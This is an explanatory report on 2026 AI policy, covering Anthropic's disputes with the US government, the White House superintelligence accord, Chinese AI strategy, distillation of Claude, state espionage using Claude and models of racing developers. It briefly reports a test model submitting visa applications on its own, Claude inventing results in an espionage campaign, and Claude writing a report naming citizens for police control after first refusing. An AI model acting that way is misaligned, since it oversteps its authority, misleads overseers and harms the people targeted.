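Five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work and briefed senior officials. The Defense Department had given its components, including the NSA, 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but news reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos. Anthropic told the court that it had given government partners access, but the reports about the NSA came from unnamed sources.

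Accounts of what the agency did with the model conflict. Some describe defensive work, in which staff look for flaws in software the government uses so that its makers can repair them. Others describe offensive work, in which staff use the same kind of flaws to get into foreign networks, and mention Anthropic engineers working at the agency to help its staff. These accounts also rest on unnamed sources. Both could be true, because finding a flaw is the same technical task whether it is then repaired or exploited. Offensive work would not have crossed either of Anthropic's two lines, since its terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations.

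The NSA's use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. CBS News reported in March that the Pentagon's removal order allowed exemptions for critical missions with no alternative. An exemption might explain the NSA's use, but it would also mean that officials trusted Anthropic's software with some of the country's most sensitive work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it wanted to work on Mythos with a company that supposedly posed an intolerable security risk.

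In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models over security concerns, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. Michael had justified the designation by warning that Anthropic might disable its model when the military needed it, but in this case the White House caused the loss of access.

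The episode shows how much an exceptional product can strengthen Anthropic's position in negotiations. Hegseth could replace Claude for office work and analysis because several rivals sold similar products. In April, however, few models matched Mythos at finding software flaws, and on April 17, less than two months after Trump had vowed never to do business with Anthropic again, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. That advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up, and in 2026 competitors have usually caught up quickly.

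### The White House accord

In late 2026 the administration turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers how the companies control their own models. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the appeals court, and it remained a designated supply-chain risk.

Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force adopted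 its charter in mid-October. It told the companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported what they agreed.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
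|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that check models' behaviour and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

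A company can hire an auditor within four weeks, but the auditor will have little time to learn how a frontier model works before the January deadlines. The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Defying officials could still hurt a company, because they buy its products and can restrict its models, as Anthropic learned in June.

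None of the December deadlines covers what the government may do with AI. They would not have settled the disputes over Maven, Unit 8200 or Claude, all of which concerned a customer's conduct rather than a malfunctioning model.

### Should an intelligence chief steer AI policy?

An intelligence chief can see evidence that a civilian regulator may not. If foreign spies are trying to steal a model, or a hostile intelligence service is using one to break into power stations, Clayton can read the classified reports and warn the company. Companies may also be more willing to disclose a dangerous flaw to an official who can keep it secret. Much of the work that Trump's June memorandum gave to the intelligence agencies, such as testing models and protecting them from theft, overlaps with what the task force needs to know.

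Clayton's career strengthens the case. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts and disclosures, so he knows the system of auditors and board committees that the accord imitates. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the task force is concentrating on existing law. Those reviews came within three weeks of his appointment, before any company had met or missed a deadline.

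The main objection is a conflict of interest. Clayton leads agencies that want the best models quickly and with few restrictions, yet he now helps decide how careful their suppliers must be. He and the attorney general also approve the Section 702 orders that companies receive. A company worried about surveillance would have to raise its concerns with an official responsible for some of that surveillance, and it might keep quiet while seeking contracts or approval for a new model.

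Secrecy makes the conflict harder to check. Intelligence officials have good reasons to classify details of a cyberattack, but they could also classify information to hide an embarrassing failure by a supplier they depend on. They also have little experience with problems such as chatbots that harm children or mislead customers. The FTC's chairman can cover some of those gaps and has legal powers over unfair or deceptive business practices that the director of national intelligence lacks.

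An intelligence chief is therefore poorly placed to judge disputes between AI companies and his own agencies, though he can advise well on threats to those companies. Congress could give the disputes to a body that doesn't buy the models or use them for surveillance. If Congress does not, the task force could publish the auditors' findings, with secrets removed, so that outsiders could see whether it treats a useful supplier more leniently than a troublesome one.

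## How do China and other states compete through companies and spies?

China's government, like the US government, gets most of its AI from companies, but a Chinese company that objects to how the state uses its models can't take the dispute to an independent court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, while no Chinese developer is known to have tried anything similar. China and other states also try to obtain technology from American AI developers, and some use American AI assistants for espionage. Much of the public evidence of both activities comes from the American companies.

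### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030 its core AI industry was also to be worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time.

The plan left ministries and local governments to find the money and choose the projects. That November the science ministry named four companies to what became known as the national AI team and gave each a field in which to build tools for others. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. SenseTime, a computer-vision company, joined in 2018, and ten more, including Huawei and Xiaomi, joined in 2019.

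Chinese officials could not pick all of the country's leading AI companies in advance. Alibaba now makes some of China's strongest models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were not founded until 2023.

The plan also called for military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes and military technology for civilian ones. Xi Jinping had made this a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a commission to promote it. Officials fund shared laboratories, encourage universities to do defence research and open military purchasing to private companies. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's efforts to buy from start-ups. The main difference is that a Chinese company risks more than an American one by declining to take part.

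### What the intelligence law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help.

Many American officials conclude that every Chinese company is an arm of the state. The law contains no exception for private companies or for foreign customers' data, and it gives a company no clear way to challenge a request. In 2019 Huawei relied on a legal opinion that Chinese law could not force it to spy through its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that legal limits would not protect a company from a demand the Communist Party cared about. The authorities have also shown that they can punish defiance. In November 2020 they stopped the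 share sale of the payments company Ant less than two weeks after Jack Ma, who controlled it, criticised financial regulators.

Other specialists think the rules are looser in practice. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2024 that foreign critics put too much weight on Article 7, whose general duty to cooperate resembles those in other Chinese laws. The law's penalty for obstruction is a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the conduct is also a crime. Companies sometimes do things the government dislikes. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, moved abroad and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report. The authorities also investigated other AI start-ups that had left.

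The Manus case supports both views, because the founders acted without the state's approval and the state then exerted its authority over them abroad. A Chinese company probably can't refuse a direct demand from state security, but it isn't necessarily following orders when it trains a model or cheats a competitor.

### What the Chinese military buys

The best evidence of what companies supply to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its purchasing notices. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched about 66,000 records from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and found 343 AI contracts. Most of the 273 suppliers they identified were private companies, and only 22 were on US export-control or sanctions lists. The researchers estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI for tasks such as analysing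 images, predicting equipment failures and steering drones.

In 2025 Cole McFaul and colleagues at the same centre examined 2,857 contracts awarded to some 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups still led, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts were companies that declared no state ownership, so military-civil fusion has brought new suppliers to the PLA. The awards don't show whether the products worked, and the PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. Another study from the centre in early 2026 covered thousands of PLA requests for bids, which show only what officers wanted.

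The PLA took up DeepSeek's models quickly because it could run them on its own machines. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours, but the claim doesn't show that the assessments were any good. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA also described an intelligence tool they had built on a foreign model, Meta's downloadable Llama, without Meta's permission.

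Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two more recent cases. In one, a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA gave Moonshot's Kimi footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. In the other, engineers used DeepSeek to build a city's police force a system that compared people's movements with police records.

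### What Chinese experts see as obstacles

Chinese military writers have been less confident than the purchases might suggest. In a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre reviewed 64 Chinese journal articles by defence specialists from 2017 to 2022. The specialists worried that the PLA lacked good military data, that its networks and sensors might fail in combat, and that it could not test AI well enough for commanders to trust it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own. Some of the specialists may have stressed problems to win money for solving them, and none wrote about the language models the PLA uses now.

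Company leaders have been more worried about chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the export ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, gave a chance of 20 per cent or less that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. At the same event Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap with the United States might be widening.

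By July, however, Tang was predicting that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027, Axios reported. He sells models and so has an incentive to be optimistic, but his company's GLM-5.2 had come close to the leading American models.

### Keeping China's best models at home

As Chinese models improved, officials began to consider how to protect them. The Straits Times, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the commerce ministry led meetings in mid-2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The restrictions could cover downloadable models as well as closed ones, but might apply only to future releases. One source said officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and limiting who may invest in AI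 start-ups.

In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-tier system for open models. Developers would only have to register basic models, while more advanced ones would need a security review. The most sensitive would stay inside China or not be released to the public.

The officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. But restricting exports would hurt China too, because its companies have won foreign users by offering cheap, downloadable models. Developers also can't recall models that people abroad have already copied. Reuters could not establish whether or when any restriction would take effect.

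### Insiders

Employees can steal AI technology using the access their jobs give them. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains models. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors accused him in March 2024 of taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. His company promised in a document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

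The indictment dated the copying from May 2022 to May 2023, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Google did not learn of any uploads until December 2023, 19 months after they began.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that files open to thousands of Google employees were hardly secret. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Their evidence included his application to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, in which he offered to help China match international computing power. The verdict doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited or directed him.

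In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, which has not been proven. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

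The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. Prosecutors charged him with illegal interception, not with spying for Saudi Arabia. But Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told CNBC that the case "shows the lengths that people will go to" to rival America's lead, as Frudd reported for The Epoch Times. Someone could plant such a recorder for a rival company, for a foreign government or over a personal grievance.

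### Network intrusion

Hackers were stealing from technology companies before the current race began. In January 2010 Google disclosed that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. American agencies also spy on technology companies. The NSA tapped the links between Google's data centres, and documents from Edward Snowden show that it also broke into Huawei's servers.

In the best-known intrusion at an AI developer, a hacker read employees' discussions on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Later in 2024, OpenAI said its defences had stopped malicious emails that a suspected Chinese group had sent to its employees.

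A model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief who copied them would have the model itself. No leading developer appears to have confirmed that a foreign state has copied the weights of one of its closed frontier models. That is only modest reassurance, because OpenAI's breach stayed secret for more than a year and a company may not notice a careful intruder.

### Distillation

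Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a company can copy some of a competitor's progress without breaking into its systems. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

In early 2025 OpenAI said DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 it repeated the charge in a memo to Congress, according to Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's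 *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and given counts for five of them. The last column shows each count divided by the number of days in the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
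| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts measure how much these companies used Claude, not how much their models gained from it. The Alibaba figures for June and September overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The counts also don't show that China obtained the abilities of Mythos. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* described Alibaba's campaign as an attempt to reach Mythos Preview's capabilities. Anthropic later said it had seen no attempts to distil that model, and that Alibaba had targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were open to the public.

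Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period from customers who thought they were using Kimi. This is how the footage from Chengdu reached an American company, along with login details for a Russian government database that an IT operator had entered into DeepSeek.

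### How the accused companies replied

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's charge by late February 2026, according to Liu, but its researchers had addressed part of it earlier. They told reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that they had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which may have contained text written by other AI systems. Their answer covers only R1, not the conduct that Anthropic alleged in 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*.

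*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a defense of the industry by Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven developers.

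AI experts outside Moonshot raised a better objection when American critics accused the company of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some stressed K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report, which came later, provides evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but doesn't establish how much those answers contributed to K3.

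Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had trained Claude on other people's work. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes Elon Musk, a competitor, making that point. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and music publishers are suing it over song lyrics, which it says it can legally use. This weakens its moral case but is irrelevant to whether the accused companies did what it alleges.

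### Commercial rivalry or state policy?

Commercial motives are enough to explain most of what Anthropic describes. A company that distils a strong model saves money and time, and Chinese developers compete hard with one another as well as with American ones. SenseTime and MiniMax did not need the state's help for the activities Anthropic reports. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company.

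The argument that copying American models is Chinese state policy rests mainly on who benefits. Beijing has wanted to lead in AI since 2017, and the PLA can use the resulting models. The White House warned in April 2026 about foreign efforts to copy American models on an industrial scale. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba is challenging the listing in a federal court in California, The Free Press Journal reports.

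But Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies, and its report describes no order or payment from a ministry. The relayed requests are also hard to reconcile with a state operation, because a government that planned the campaign would be unlikely to let Moonshot send surveillance footage of streets outside PLA buildings to an American company with customers in US intelligence. They also suggest that Chinese companies don't always put the state's interests first.

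Most plausibly, companies distil models for commercial reasons and the state benefits from the results. That is enough to create a security problem. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also reports from its own research that they can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

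Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. It says that China's progress depends partly on copying, and that copying on this scale needs advanced chips, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the controls failed. The argument is partly reasonable, but Anthropic also says that distillation needs only a fraction of the computing power of independent development. If so, chip controls will do less to stop distillation than controls on who can use the models. Anthropic would gain from either, since both would hold back competitors.

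### Spying with an American assistant

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. It also found that Claude had sometimes invented results, so the group had to check Claude's claims.

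Anthropic's September 2026 report describes many more operations, and The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* summarises the main cases. The table lists a selection.

| Purpose | Scale | Whom Anthropic holds responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur units in Syria's army | Chats from more than 100 WhatsApp groups | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
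| Briefing officials on dissidents and foreign news coverage | 15 to more than 30 articles a day | A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) |
| Breaking into foreign government and other networks | About 50 organisations | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, including two university students |
| Profiling Iranians at home and abroad | 16 accounts; one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year | Units tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) |
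| Spying on Ukraine's government and drone suppliers | More than 20 organisations | A group resembling Midnight Blizzard, which Washington links to Russian foreign intelligence |
| Monitoring Mali's mobile phones | A system designed for about 25 million SIM cards | Probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service |

Some users had military aims. An Iranian-linked operator gathered public data on American warships in the region and asked for advice on targeting them. A user in China built software for overcoming air defences and added 12 targets in Taiwan to its simulation.

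Claude mostly replaced staff. The user recruiting in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages and translated the replies. Anthropic also reports that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which produced thousands of investigations a month. That figure doesn't measure their accuracy or usefulness, but even a bad report can endanger a dissident. Claude refused one Chinese user's request for a report on suppressing unrest, then wrote it when the user tried again. The report named ten private citizens for the police to control.

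### How sure is the attribution?

Anthropic can see what a user types and how an account connects to its service, but not who employs the user. Its investigators therefore infer a sponsor from clues such as language, targets and official document formats. Some clues are strong. One user in the religious affairs operation said they worked in information security for the Chinese state, and account information linked the Taiwan simulation to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

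An operation's targets are weaker evidence of who is behind it. Chinese state security wants information about Uyghurs in Syria, but a contractor might also gather it in the hope of selling the agency a report. For this reason, Anthropic's stated confidence ranges from low to high, a difference that is lost when press summaries call every case a "Chinese operation".

After the November 2025 report, some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others needed to check its claims. The September report included such traces for many cases. Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's theft through hotel wireless networks in July 2026. Most of the other attributions still depend on records that only Anthropic can read.

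The governments concerned have admitted nothing. China rejected the 2025 accusation. In September its foreign ministry said it was not aware of the new report and opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times. The Russian embassy in Washington and Iran's mission to the United Nations did not reply to questions.

Anthropic can also catch only people who use Claude. An intelligence service that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no record with any developer. Claude helped write the Malian system, but the finished system was designed to run this way. The published cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably over-represent contractors, students and local police offices relative to the most careful services.

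## Does competition make developers less careful?

AI developers say competition has made them less careful in some decisions, though nobody has measured how large the effect is. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on some of their best models after safety failures, even though rivals could use the time to catch up. The theory that competition makes developers less careful is older than most of the evidence, and it explains how a race could go wrong better than it explains how often that happens.

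### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

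A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety.

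Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points, which adds about 0.0067 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it now has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut their safety.

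Both continue until the gain from a further cut equals the cost. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. For *n* teams it lies at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *s* is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Each team still has an even chance of winning. The cuts have gained them nothing, and both would have been better off at complete safety.

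### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Now suppose the teams have some information about capability, which is 1.2 for one team and 0.9 for the other. If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that it leads by only 0.3. With a safety level above 0.3, it could lose to a rival that took no precautions, so it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

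Knowledge can also lower the risk. If the capabilities were 1.4 and 0.3, the leader could see that it would win even if it took every precaution, and the risk would fall to zero. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* = 1.5 and averages over all possible capabilities.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
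| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know about neither themselves nor their rivals. Whether it is better for teams to know about both than only about themselves depends on how hostile the teams are to each other.

An intelligence agency that reports on foreign AI can change how carefully its own country's developers work, because they are under more pressure to cut corners when they believe a rival is close behind than when they believe it is far behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The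 government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Stealing a rival's technology affects safety differently from observing it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model in which safety is greatest when the leader is far ahead, because the leader can then be more careful. Stealing the leader's methods shrinks that lead.

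Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the fastest team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, the chance that a team with speed *k*₁ beats one with speed *k*₂ is

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 95 per cent if *m* is 10. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners buys so little that the teams stay safe whatever they know. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads almost settle the race. In *information in risky technology races*, their summary of the work, they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

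### What the model leaves out

The race in the model ends when someone wins. The commercial AI race has had no winner so far, and a lead now lasts only weeks. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Latecomers can also do better than pioneers by learning from their research and mistakes. Both possibilities make speed less valuable, though a company in an endless race may still cut corners when the gap is small.

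In the model, safety only slows a team down. A reader in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers would have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work at all. For example, the training that taught OpenAI's early models to follow instructions also made people prefer their answers.

The model also leaves out regulators, courts and customers. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. AI companies face some of this pressure too. Alphabet's shares fell sharply over the mistake in its advertisement for Bard.

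But that mistake was easy to see. Customers can't judge hidden flaws in an AI model, and even its developer may not be able to measure them. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Askell and colleagues therefore expected the usual incentives for safety to be weaker in AI than in older industries.

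### When competitors can cooperate

Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a careful company loses little when others cheat, and if a company that cheats gains little.

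Cooperation in this sense means maintaining an acceptable level of safety while competing on everything else. The paper suggests joint safety research, outside oversight, correcting false beliefs about the race, and rewards for meeting standards. It deliberately examines pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but doesn't predict that they will happen.

A newer model may explain why company leaders warn about a technology they are racing to build. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps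 racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off on average. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a disaster someone else caused, so it might as well try to win.

By the same logic, if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, according to University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm may also want regulation because it would bind everyone. Like the Oxford model, the Chicago model shows what follows from its assumptions, not what companies actually do.

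### An experiment with a race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online, and each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

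Winners could then lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. In a nine-round race against a safe opponent, someone who always chose unsafe development would keep about 109 units on average if the maximum was 10 per cent, but 12 if it was 90 per cent. Two players who always chose safe development would get 59 each.

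The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants were not significantly more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to gambling did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Participants who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

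Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations, not proof of cause, despite the word "drives" in the title. Each choice depended on the whole history of the race, not only on the opponent's last move. Every participant also had a rival, so to learn whether competition itself makes people less careful, researchers would have to compare them with people who faced the same risks alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing a version of the game used more extreme strategies than people did, but this is weak evidence of how company boards behave.

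### Shorter tests and weaker pledges

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had been given six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but were getting only days for OpenAI's newer models. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Better tools could explain part of the reduction, and shorter tests aren't always worse.

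That month, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge what it was doing, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate. Under the new version of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could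 no longer do safety research on the strongest models. In place of the old promise, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the best evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company itself named competition as a reason. But a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has an interest in blaming its rivals. Dropping the promise also doesn't show that Anthropic tested its next model any less thoroughly. The new policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude, but it dealt with a different subject, and the shared date isn't evidence of a link.

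### The pauses of 2026

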